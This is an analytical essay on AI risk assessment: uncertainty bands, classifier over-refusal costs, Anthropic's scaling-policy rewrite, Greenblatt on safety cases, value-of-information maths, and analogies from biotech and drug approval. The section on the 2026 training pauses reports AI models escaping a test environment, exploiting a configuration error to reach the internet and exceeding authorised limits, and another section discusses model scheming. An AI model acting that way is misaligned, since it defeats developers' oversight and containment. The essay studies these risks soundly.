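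Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, are more doubtful that anyone can give precise probabilities for unprecedented events. They ask assessors to place each likelihood and severity in a broad band, such as one covering a factor of ten, and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. Broad bands better reflect what assessors know, but cautious choices within them can compound. Suppose an assessor multiplies the probabilities that a model has a dangerous ability, that someone misuses it and that the misuse causes harm. If the assessor always uses the top of a tenfold band, the product could be up to 1,000 times too high. If the true values are typically near the middle of their bands on a logarithmic scale, it will be about 30 times too high.

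Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend "ample buffer" for dangers that nobody has thought of. They argue that engineers cannot calculate a modern AI model's reliability from the failure rates of its parts, as they can for a power grid, because the model does not divide into parts in the same way. The model may also fail in ways its designers did not foresee, in which case estimates based only on known failures would be too low. Finkel similarly argues that caution in one step of a cancer risk assessment might make up for exposures that assessors had left out.

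Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they compared use firm guarantees against unacceptable events and probabilities for the wider range of risks, and they recommend the same division for AI. In one arrangement they describe, developers would model the risks, independent experts would check the risk models and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. The firm guarantees are harder to obtain. An engineer can work out from physical laws what a reactor's cooling system will do, but developers have no comparable account of how a large AI model works. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify.

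When developers add a safety buffer to their risk estimates, its placement matters as well as its size. If they multiply every final estimate by ten, the dangers stay in the same order, and anyone who thinks ten is too much can divide it back out. If they instead make each input cautious, the caution multiplies with every uncertain step. A danger with many such steps can then rank above one with few, and an outsider would have to repeat the whole calculation to find out why.

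## What too much caution costs in AI development

Adding a buffer to a risk estimate is easy to defend when the precautions that follow have few downsides. In AI development, some precautions lead to refused requests and higher prices for users, and others may make patients wait longer for a new treatment. A precaution can even make AI less safe if it takes staff away from more useful safety work or lets a less careful developer get ahead.

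### Refused requests and computing power

Developers often use a second AI system, called a classifier, to screen conversations for dangerous content such as help with weapons. Classifiers block some harmless requests and take computing power to run. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that one version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), it reported that a newer version refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic and increased computation by roughly 1%.

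Mistaken refusals affect some users much more than others. If 1% of requests are about biology and all the mistaken refusals fall on them, an overall rate of 0.05% means a rate of 5% for biology requests. A biologist would then be wrongly refused about once in every 20 biology questions, while most customers would never notice the classifier.

An over-conservative precaution can also become justified when its cost falls. Suppose the 20-unit cost of the safeguard against a 500-unit loss is entirely for computing, and it falls in the same proportion as Anthropic's computing costs did. The safeguard then costs about 0.84 units, and the threshold probability drops from 4% to 0.17%. A developer facing a 1% probability of danger would have been over-conservative to install the safeguard at the old cost, but would be right to install it at the new one.

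### Benefits that arrive later

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines what is lost by delaying superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. He counts only the interests of people alive today. In one simple calculation, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence, and would live about 1,400 years if it went well and ended ageing and disease. If failure has probability p and would kill everyone at once, launching superintelligence gives each person an expected (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years whenever p is below 97%.

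That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When the choice is between now and a year from now, the same assumptions are much kinder to caution. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, so a year's delay costs 0.7% of people their chance of a very long life. The rest benefit from whatever safety work achieves in the meantime. If the risk is p now and would be q after a year, waiting is better for people alive today when

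0.993 × (1 − q) > 1 − p.

A year's delay for safety work would be justified if the work reduced the risk from 20% to below about 19.4%, a drop of only about 0.6 percentage points.

Bostrom's fuller models include safety progress, improvements in the quality of life and a preference for earlier benefits. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

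These results depend heavily on the assumed benefits. If superintelligence only doubled the 40 years people have left, the 97% limit would fall to 50%. Counting future generations would make extinction a far greater loss and justify longer delays. Bostrom's calculation is also about delaying superintelligence itself. If one company delays one model while its rivals keep working, the world loses less but probably gains less safety too.

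### Anthropic's thresholds and the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a well-documented case of a company committing to expensive precautions and later changing its mind. Anthropic published the policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

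Anthropic's policy linked levels of capability to required safeguards. A model reached the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the higher AI R&D-5 threshold if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

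In practice this was a rule-out standard, and Anthropic was following it when it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

The promise to pause had an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made this much easier, requiring only that a rival be about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

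### What went wrong, according to Karnofsky

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy. He says a long voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted companies to work urgently on safeguards, and hoped regulators would later require what companies had tried.

Karnofsky thinks the policy worked for the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological weapons. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, while other staff dealt with complaints about false alarms and decided which customers to exempt. The policy gave them all a common goal, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved such strong protection without it. He is still unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

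Karnofsky gives security as an example of a requirement that may have drawn effort away from better uses. To meet the standard, Anthropic concentrated on preventing the theft of model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky considers those limits a pretty good bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by November 2026 Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That fits Karnofsky's worry but doesn't confirm it, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI-assisted searches were finding problems on this scale across the industry.

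Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection against theft by skilled employees who had permission to use the weights, which Karnofsky considers an unrealistic goal for the time available. Anthropic amended the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders in May 2025, the month it first applied the standard (Anthropic 2026, version history).

The next levels would have required protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the thresholds for those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then except to pause, perhaps for years, or to restrict the models so much that the effect would be similar. Employees could either gamble on long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky compares them to a runner, who will finish a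 race faster by trying for a personal record than for a world record.

The unreachable targets also put pressure on risk assessment, because Anthropic would have to slow down or stop if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

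On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like, and it still published a report on the model's sabotage risks. Two weeks later it issued a new policy without that threshold. This sequence supports Karnofsky's view that the old rule was straining the company's assessments, but a critic could also say that Anthropic removed a limit shortly before reaching it.

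### The grey zone

The early policies assumed there would be a recognisable point at which a company could show the world that its models had become dangerous. Karnofsky now thinks that was a mistake. He sees a grey zone in which a developer can't show whether a risk is low or high.

Suppose a company may call a risk low only if it can show the probability of danger is below 1%, and governments will act only if someone shows it is above 50%. If the evidence is consistent with anything from 3% to 30%, the company has to take precautions but can't persuade anyone else to. When Karnofsky wrote in February 2026, Anthropic had been in this position over biological weapons for nine months, even though it had paid for a randomised trial.

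A company that stops work in the grey zone may lose credibility. Karnofsky expects people would mostly see a lone pause as crying wolf, and rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. Williams and Freund think a pause could instead credibly signal serious risk and prompt collective action. Neither side has much evidence, because no leading developer has stopped for long to raise an alarm. The company's explanation would probably matter. If it says only that it can't yet rule out danger, rather than announcing that the model is dangerous, it can lift the precaution later without having misled anyone, even if the model proves harmless.

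A careful company that stops while others continue may also lose its lead. Suppose Anthropic would build a very powerful system with a 10% risk of catastrophe, its closest rival would build one with a 20% risk, and only the first system built matters. If Anthropic would otherwise finish first, stopping doubles the risk. Karnofsky believes some companies not far behind would treat a pause as an opportunity.

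But any company can use this argument. If each developer thinks it is the most careful, each has a reason to continue, including those that are wrong. Outsiders would need evidence that a company's safeguards are better than its rivals' before accepting its lead as a safety benefit.

### Version 3.0 and what followed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause and separated the safeguards it would maintain whatever its competitors did from those it recommended for the whole industry. It kept its existing protections, but security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights became a recommendation.

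Williams and Freund point out that under its old policy, Anthropic planned strict future safeguards and could relax them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Now it plans weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to try to match a competitor's more effective safeguard when the cost is comparable.

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the overall danger from the company's models, including some used only internally, and explains why the company decided to proceed. Karnofsky expects these reports to be more honest than the old assessments because no conclusion automatically stops the company's work.

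Later versions made smaller changes. Version 3.1, from April, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.3, from May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

The roadmap provides some early evidence about achievable targets. By 2 April, Anthropic had met two of the easier goals, which were to launch some ambitious research projects and finish an internal report. A harder goal was to test its weapons classifiers internally at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme did together. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would manage this by January 2027, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it succeeded in October 2026. That counts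 in favour of Karnofsky's approach, although Anthropic both set the target and judged the result.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the new policy's AI research threshold, the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement from a filing for investors. Anthropic based the decision on its rate of progress and the future models it expected, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

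The new threshold uses the test that Anthropic had previously applied to AI R&D-5, for which the old policy would have required safeguards the company did not expect to have. Under version 3, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant roadmap goals. The company therefore made the declaration once it carried much lighter obligations, as one would expect from Karnofsky's account. But companies that sell shares to the public must disclose important risks, so the filing might have led Anthropic to make the same statement under the old policy.

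### The case against the rewrite

Williams and Freund worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They expect a weaker reaction if the company publishes a report that admits to a high risk but defends the release. They are less troubled than some critics because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

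Other people had believed the promise. Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, had said in an interview that the company should pause and put all its efforts into safety if it could not make a model safe. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The company has now given people a reason to discount its next promises, including the roadmap. If it should never have made the original commitment, this loss of credibility is also a result of excessive caution.

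Anthropic also has a financial interest in concluding that caution costs too much. Industries can greatly overestimate such costs, as they did for the vinyl chloride limit. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the company's share prospectus as a plan to speed up its AI research with AI, and a warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. On this reading, slowing down would threaten Anthropic's core business.

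*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, another post by thezvi, recounts an exchange between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin's complaints included the abandoned commitment, computing deals worth $500 billion and a draft bill that would override significant parts of state AI law. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, such as very strict biological filtering, a delay to the Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees these were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. The two lists are compatible, because a company can give up revenue for safety on many occasions and still misjudge a precaution that threatens its position in the industry.

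Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. In their view, on failing to meet its own requirements, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or used the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that it was adding little to the overall risk. They prefer that it dropped the promise and explained why.

They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances. They suggest inexpensive commitments it could have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

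Williams and Freund argued that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports compulsory assessments but doubts that they would constrain an unwilling company, which could meet the requirement with a report that reveals little.

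### Greenblatt's argument about safety cases

In early 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that companies would not stop AI development for lack of proof that it was safe. He estimated a less than 20% chance that they would make a high-assurance safety case for the first AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, if it arrived within four years. Such a case would have to show that the system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe.

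He suggests a total risk of 0.25% over a company's lifetime as a possible standard. He guesses that if there were no outside pressure, proceeding without further delay would be acceptable at about this level, and he has some sympathy for 1%. Like Bostrom, he weighs the risk against the number of people who would die during a delay.

One obstacle is security. Greenblatt thinks a company would need to protect its models against the most determined efforts of the most capable governments. The research organisation RAND has described that level of security as currently impossible.

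The other main obstacle is scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. Even if nearly all the evidence turned out to be reassuring, which Greenblatt thinks has about a 15% chance, he would still put the probability of scheming at around 3%. Lowering that to 0.25% requires further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13:1, meaning it is 13 times as likely to appear if the system is safe as if it isn't. The exact ratio is a little over 12, since 3% is odds of about 1 to 32 and 0.25% is odds of 1 to 399.

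A developer could close this gap by showing that the model isn't scheming or that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it were. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that protections against a scheming model could not reduce the risk tenfold without too great a burden. A tenfold reduction would still leave a risk of 0.3%.

The table shows how many times smaller the risk would have to become, which depends on the standard and the starting estimate.

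| Permitted risk | Starting from 3% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 12 times | 80 times |
| 1% | 3 times | 20 times |
| 5% | already met | 4 times |

The 3% figure is Greenblatt's judgment, and he expects such estimates to depend strongly on people's prior beliefs. Someone two to four times as optimistic would still need to cut the risk by a factor of three to six to reach 0.25%. The 0.25% limit must also cover stolen models and people who use AI to seize power, so the requirement for scheming alone would be stricter. At a 5% standard, reassuring evidence about scheming could be enough, but Greenblatt thinks the security problem would probably remain.

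AI systems could speed up safety work. Greenblatt optimistically estimates that they might add the equivalent of six years of research. But about five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need safety cases of their own.

He therefore expects that a company that insisted on a high-assurance case would have to pause for many years and would stop being competitive. He doubts any company would do this alone, and thinks the more responsible ones usually shouldn't. He expects companies would continue even if they believed they were imposing a 5% risk of existential catastrophe each year, though some might stop if their leaders thought the risk was above 50%.

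Greenblatt concludes that estimating how large a risk is, known as risk analysis, is often a better aim for technical work than making a safety case. If a company will release a model whether or not the safety case succeeds, a test that can only support or undermine the case will not change what the company does. A risk estimate could still help the company choose between protections or decide which danger to work on first.

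That inference holds only if somebody acts on the estimate. A company that would do the same thing at 3% and at 30% gains nothing from learning which figure is right. Greenblatt recognises this, and favours work that either helps developers choose better methods or could produce evidence of danger clear enough to convince outsiders.

The case for preferring risk analysis to safety cases also assumes that no regulator can stop the company. Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block a model's training or release if they judged its risks unacceptable. A failed safety case could then lead regulators to block the model, so requiring the company to prove its claim would matter. A company that only has to publish an estimate can adjust its assumptions until the figure looks tolerable. Risk analysis is therefore the better tool for staff at a company that will go ahead regardless, but regulators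 who can refuse permission have good reason to demand a safety case.

### The training pauses of 2026

Karnofsky similarly predicted in February 2026 that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Before the end of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped some of their training.

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says that for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from scored attempts, for models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer, according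 to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It strengthened its defences during the pause and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that its tests had found previously unknown weaknesses, which it then repaired. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

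No incident prompted Anthropic's longest delay. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would postpone the initial training of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, and would wait longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

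These events refute the simple claim that companies will not stop. Anthropic's delay is also evidence against Karnofsky's prediction, if six weeks is significant. However, Amodei presented the delay as a new, higher standard, not as something the policy required. thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but it did so within weeks of selling its shares.

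Greenblatt's narrower claim still holds. He expected companies to accept short delays but not to wait years for a high-assurance safety case, and none of the pauses came close to such a wait. OpenAI restarted after fixing specific weaknesses. Amodei still calls a general halt "infeasible and undesirable", and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. That puts the burden of proof on those who think a system is dangerous, rather than on the company, as the original policy did.

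The harm from the pauses was probably small compared with the losses that people feared. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead over another American company. Amodei puts the lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most, and six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. OpenAI gave up or postponed whatever GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned, and has not published a figure for it.

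There is little sign that the delays hurt the companies with customers or investors. thezvi judged that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, even though OpenAI paused training twice that quarter. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. This is weak evidence that longer pauses would do as little harm, because a share price can move for many reasons on a single day and a training delay may not affect sales until a later model is due.

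AI development also accelerated despite the pauses. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). At that speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it would have at the old speed without stopping. Anthropic postponed only one stage of training for one model, so its slowdown was probably smaller.

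## When it pays to measure the risk

A company that pauses training or adds a safeguard can meanwhile study whether the precaution is needed. But studies take time and money, and some cannot change what the company does next. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after seeing a measurement instead of before. A study is worth running only if that gain outweighs the time and money spent on it.

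### What a study is worth

Suppose a developer is considering the 20-unit safeguard against a 500-unit loss and estimates a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Without a study, the developer installs the safeguard because 10% is above the 4% threshold.

If the developer could first learn whether the model is dangerous, they would install the safeguard only if it was, at an average cost of 10% of 20, or 2 units. Perfect information is therefore worth 20 − 2 = 18 units. No study of this model can be worth more, so the developer can turn down any study that costs over 18 units, however accurate it is.

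Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose one correctly flags 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the developer applied it to 1,000 models like this one, the average results would be as follows.

| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Probability of danger after this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Negative | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

The developer keeps the safeguard after a positive result and drops it after a negative one, because the remaining 2.3% risk is below the 4% threshold. The average loss per model is then 2.5 units from the safeguard and 10 from the 20 dangerous models that the study misses. The total is 12.5 units instead of 20, so the study is worth 7.5 units per model.

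A study that detects only 50% of dangerous models, with a 5% false-alarm rate, has no value to the developer because it can't change the decision. A negative result lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 5.5%, and the developer would drop the safeguard only below 4%. With the same false-alarm rate, a study has to detect about 64% of dangerous models before it can change the decision.

For a developer who would otherwise install the safeguard, the value of a study is

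20 × P(negative result) − 500 × P(negative result and danger),

or zero if that figure is negative. The first term is the saving from dropping the safeguard, and the second is the harm from dropping it by mistake. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 90% adds 4.8 units to the value. Letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 15% takes away only 1.8. This developer should therefore spend more effort on catching dangerous models than on clearing harmless ones.

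Two studies that are worthless separately can be useful together. If the developer runs the 50% study twice and the errors are independent, two negative results lower the probability of danger to 3.0%, and the pair is worth 4.2 units. The second study adds no information if it misses the same dangerous models as the first.

The value also depends on what the developer believed beforehand.

| Probability of danger before the study | Perfect information | Study that detects 80% | Study that detects 50% |
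|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 4% | 19.2 | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| 10% | 18 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Information is worth most at the threshold, where the developer has no idea which choice is better. At 1%, the developer starts without a safeguard and runs the study to decide whether to add one. Even the 50% study can justify adding a safeguard to a model that seemed safe, because a positive result raises the probability to 9%. The same study may be too weak to justify removing a safeguard from a model that seemed risky.

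### Waiting, and results that go out of date

These figures hold only if the study's result is available immediately. If the study takes three months and the model is in use for a year, with costs and risks spread evenly, the result can help only in the remaining nine months. The study's value then falls from 7.5 units to about 5.6.

Even that assumes the safeguard stays in place during the study. A developer who runs the model without it for those three months faces an expected loss of 12.5 units, compared with 5 units for keeping it. The 7.5-unit difference is more than the study is worth, so this developer would have done better to keep the safeguard all year and skip the study.

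A result can also become outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with guidance from over 100 experts, found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. At that pace, a finding that AI cannot do something may be wrong within months. Even a small change to a model can undo a reassuring result. In the example, a negative result from the 80% study leaves a 2.3% probability of danger. If the developer then updates the model, and the update has a 1.8% chance of making a harmless model dangerous, the probability returns to 4%.

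Some measurements stay valid when a company releases a new model, such as the number of criminals who attempt a certain crime or the difficulty of a laboratory procedure for someone without AI. A developer can use these results for many models and divide the cost of each study among them.

An expensive study may not change the decision, as happened with Anthropic's randomised trial on biological weapons. The trial could still have been worth running, because the value of information depends on which results seemed possible beforehand. Greenblatt's doubt about tests that would change nobody's actions is a more serious objection, because it applies before anyone runs the test.

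### Free evidence

A developer could seemingly only gain from a study that costs nothing and takes no time. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds an early version of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had written a similar one in an unpublished note.

Let E(a | e) be the expected loss from action a after result e. The proof compares two quantities:

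average over e of [smallest E(a | e) over all a] ≤ smallest over a of [average over e of E(a | e)].

The left side is the expected loss when the chooser sees the study's result before picking the best action, and the right side is the expected loss when they pick one action for all results. The left side cannot be larger, because someone who sees the result can ignore it. The right side equals the expected loss without the study, since the probabilities after each result average to the original probability. The left side is 12.5 with the 80% study and 20 with the 50% study, while the right side is 20 with either.

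The theorem holds only if the chooser minimises expected loss and updates probabilities in the standard way, although Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends it to evidence that the chooser isn't sure of. Looking must also leave the payoffs unchanged. Pruss (2026) gives the example of someone betting on the petrol in a car, who can start the engine to learn more. Starting it burns petrol, which may make the bet worse by more than the information is worth. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false".

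### A cautious chooser who would rather not know

Good's theorem can also fail for someone who uses maxmin expected utility, which judges each option by the least favourable probability in a set.

Evidence often does help someone who chooses this way. Suppose one group of experts puts the probability of danger at 1% and another puts it at 10%, on opposite sides of the 4% threshold. A positive result from the 80% study would raise their estimates to 14% and 64%, and a negative result would lower them to 0.2% and 2.3%. Either result puts both estimates on the same side of the threshold, so the experts would agree about the safeguard even though they still disagreed about the probability.

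Now take a fair coin and an unrelated event whose probability, q, could be anything from 0 to 1. Somebody tosses the coin and reports only whether it "matched" the event. A match means either that the coin landed heads and the event happened, or that it landed tails and the event did not happen. The probability of a match is 50% whatever q is. But the probability of heads after a match is

0.5q / (0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)) = q,

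and after a mismatch it is 1 − q. The chooser was sure that heads had a 50% chance. After either report, all they can say is that the chance lies somewhere between 0 and 1.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, use the term dilation for cases where the range of probabilities for an event widens no matter which outcome is observed. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with the familiar result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

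Suppose the chooser can pay 40 units for a bet that returns 100 if the coin landed heads. Before hearing the report, they accept the bet because its expected gain is 10 units. After hearing it, they refuse because the least favourable probability of heads is zero. They know in advance that they will refuse the bet whichever report they hear, so they would pay up to 10 units not to hear it.

One reply is that the wide range is accurate. Once the chooser learns that the coin and the event matched, they know that the coin landed heads exactly if the event happened, but they know nothing about the event. This defends the belief, but it doesn't explain why a sensible person should pay to avoid acquiring it.

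Another reply is that the chooser should settle on a plan before the report and keep to it. Taking the bet whatever the report says has an expected gain of 10 for every value of q, so hearing the report does no harm. But someone who follows this plan has to accept a bet they would refuse if they applied their own rule at that moment. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's theorem does not carry over to imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing decision theories, but that much depends on how a theory handles a sequence of choices.

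The problem also shrinks as the range narrows. If q is known to lie between 45% and 55%, the chance of heads after the report lies in the same range. The bet is still worth taking at 45%, so the chooser has no reason to avoid the report. On this view, the mistake is to treat every probability from 0 to 1 as possible when there is some evidence about the event.

Dilation can arise in an ordinary safety test if nobody knows how often the test detects danger. Suppose everyone accepts a 10% chance of danger and a 5% false-alarm rate, but the detection rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The probability of danger is then between 0 and 69% after a positive result, and between 0 and 10.5% after a negative one. Either result turns the initial estimate of 10% into a range.

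The more expensive safeguard costs 300 units and has a threshold of 60%. Before the test, a maxmin chooser does without it and expects to lose 50 units. They would install it after a positive result, because the probability might then be 69%. But before the result is known, the worst possibility is that the test detects nothing and every positive result is a false alarm. The chooser would then waste an average of 13.5 units on the safeguard, so they would pay up to that much to avoid a free test. They could instead plan to ignore the result, but ignoring a warning that may be real is an odd way to be cautious. A developer who instead uses a best estimate of 80% for the detection rate would value the test at 2.5 units.

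### Tumour-virus DNA in bacteria

In the 1970s, after biologists learned to move genes from one species into another, they had to choose between assuming the worst and running a test. Nobody knew whether the resulting organisms, which carry recombinant DNA, could cause disease. One fear was that common gut bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus would spread cancer. After a voluntary moratorium and a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that banned some experiments and required strict containment for many others.

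Scientists at the NIH then tested the fear. They inserted the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours in rodents, into a weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. In a maximum-containment laboratory, they gave mice the live bacteria by mouth and by injection. The bacteria did not infect the mice. Some of the purified recombinant DNA did, but far less readily than the virus itself.

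A negative result was informative because a tiny dose of polyoma is enough to infect a mouse. If bacteria had spread the virus effectively, the test would probably have detected it. The scientists also kept the strictest precautions in place until they had the answer. The NIH had already eased its guidelines in December 1978, after expert reviews, and the polyoma results helped the case for relaxing them further.

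But the experiments tested only one virus in one weakened strain. They could not rule out harm from bacteria that made a toxin or a hormone, which could hurt people without passing on an infection. Testing a limited number of animals can also miss a rare event. If none of 100 animals becomes infected, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and an accident that rare could matter a great deal once thousands of laboratories use the technique.

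Critics also questioned why the scientists chose this test. An account in Grist, which relies on the historian Susan Wright and appears to describe the same programme, quotes from the transcript of a planning meeting. One participant said that using known pathogens would make more sense scientifically but was the wrong direction politically. Others wanted a simple experiment that would look good in the newspapers. According to Grist, some test animals did develop tumours, and no major journal published the result. The claim about publication is doubtful, because the NIH team published its tumour tests in hamsters in *Science* in 1979. The complaint about the choice of test is stronger, because if people choose an experiment that they expect to reassure the public, a reassuring result is weaker evidence about the dangers they decided not to test.

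### Is drug approval too strict?

Drug regulators have to decide how strong a result must be before they act on it. By convention, a useless drug may have no more than a 2.5% chance of looking effective in a trial. Lowering that chance without enlarging the trial makes a good drug more likely to fail.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked whether the 2.5% standard is right for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They used data on how much harm each disease does to weigh approving a useless drug against rejecting a good one, then looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm. In their 2015 working paper of the same title, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer was 27.9%, more than ten times the standard. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, 2.5% was too lenient.

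If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a good drug under the 2.5% standard, it would have about a 98.7% chance under the looser 27.9% standard, so far fewer good drugs would be lost. But if only one candidate drug in five works, the share of approved drugs that are useless would rise from 11% to 53%. That can be a reasonable exchange for patients who are dying and have no other treatment, but it would be a terrible one for people with a mild illness.

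The exact thresholds depend on how much harm each of the two mistakes is estimated to do. A lenient standard might also encourage companies to submit weaker drugs, which would make the balance of harms worse. The general conclusion that one threshold cannot suit every disease is more secure than the figure of 27.9%. Regulators still rely heavily on the conventional error rate. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) lists calibration to that rate as its first approach to designing Bayesian trials, which can combine new results with earlier information.

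Under the drug system, companies also have to produce the evidence, by running trials before they can sell a drug. Most AI risk management is still voluntary, so governments often have to decide what to do about a risk that nobody was required to measure.

### How much evidence AI policy should wait for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the government's problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report says evidence is slow to arrive because developers keep much of what they know private and tests before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. The best systems also improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws typically take years. The report makes no policy recommendations.

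*A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), a statement by Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, proposes that "highly committal" policies should require strong evidence of the risk, because laws passed without a clear understanding may do more harm than good. The statement appeared during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models. Transformer observed at the time that many people calling for evidence-based policy were critics of the bill and doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, he also said that policy had to rest on empirical evidence.

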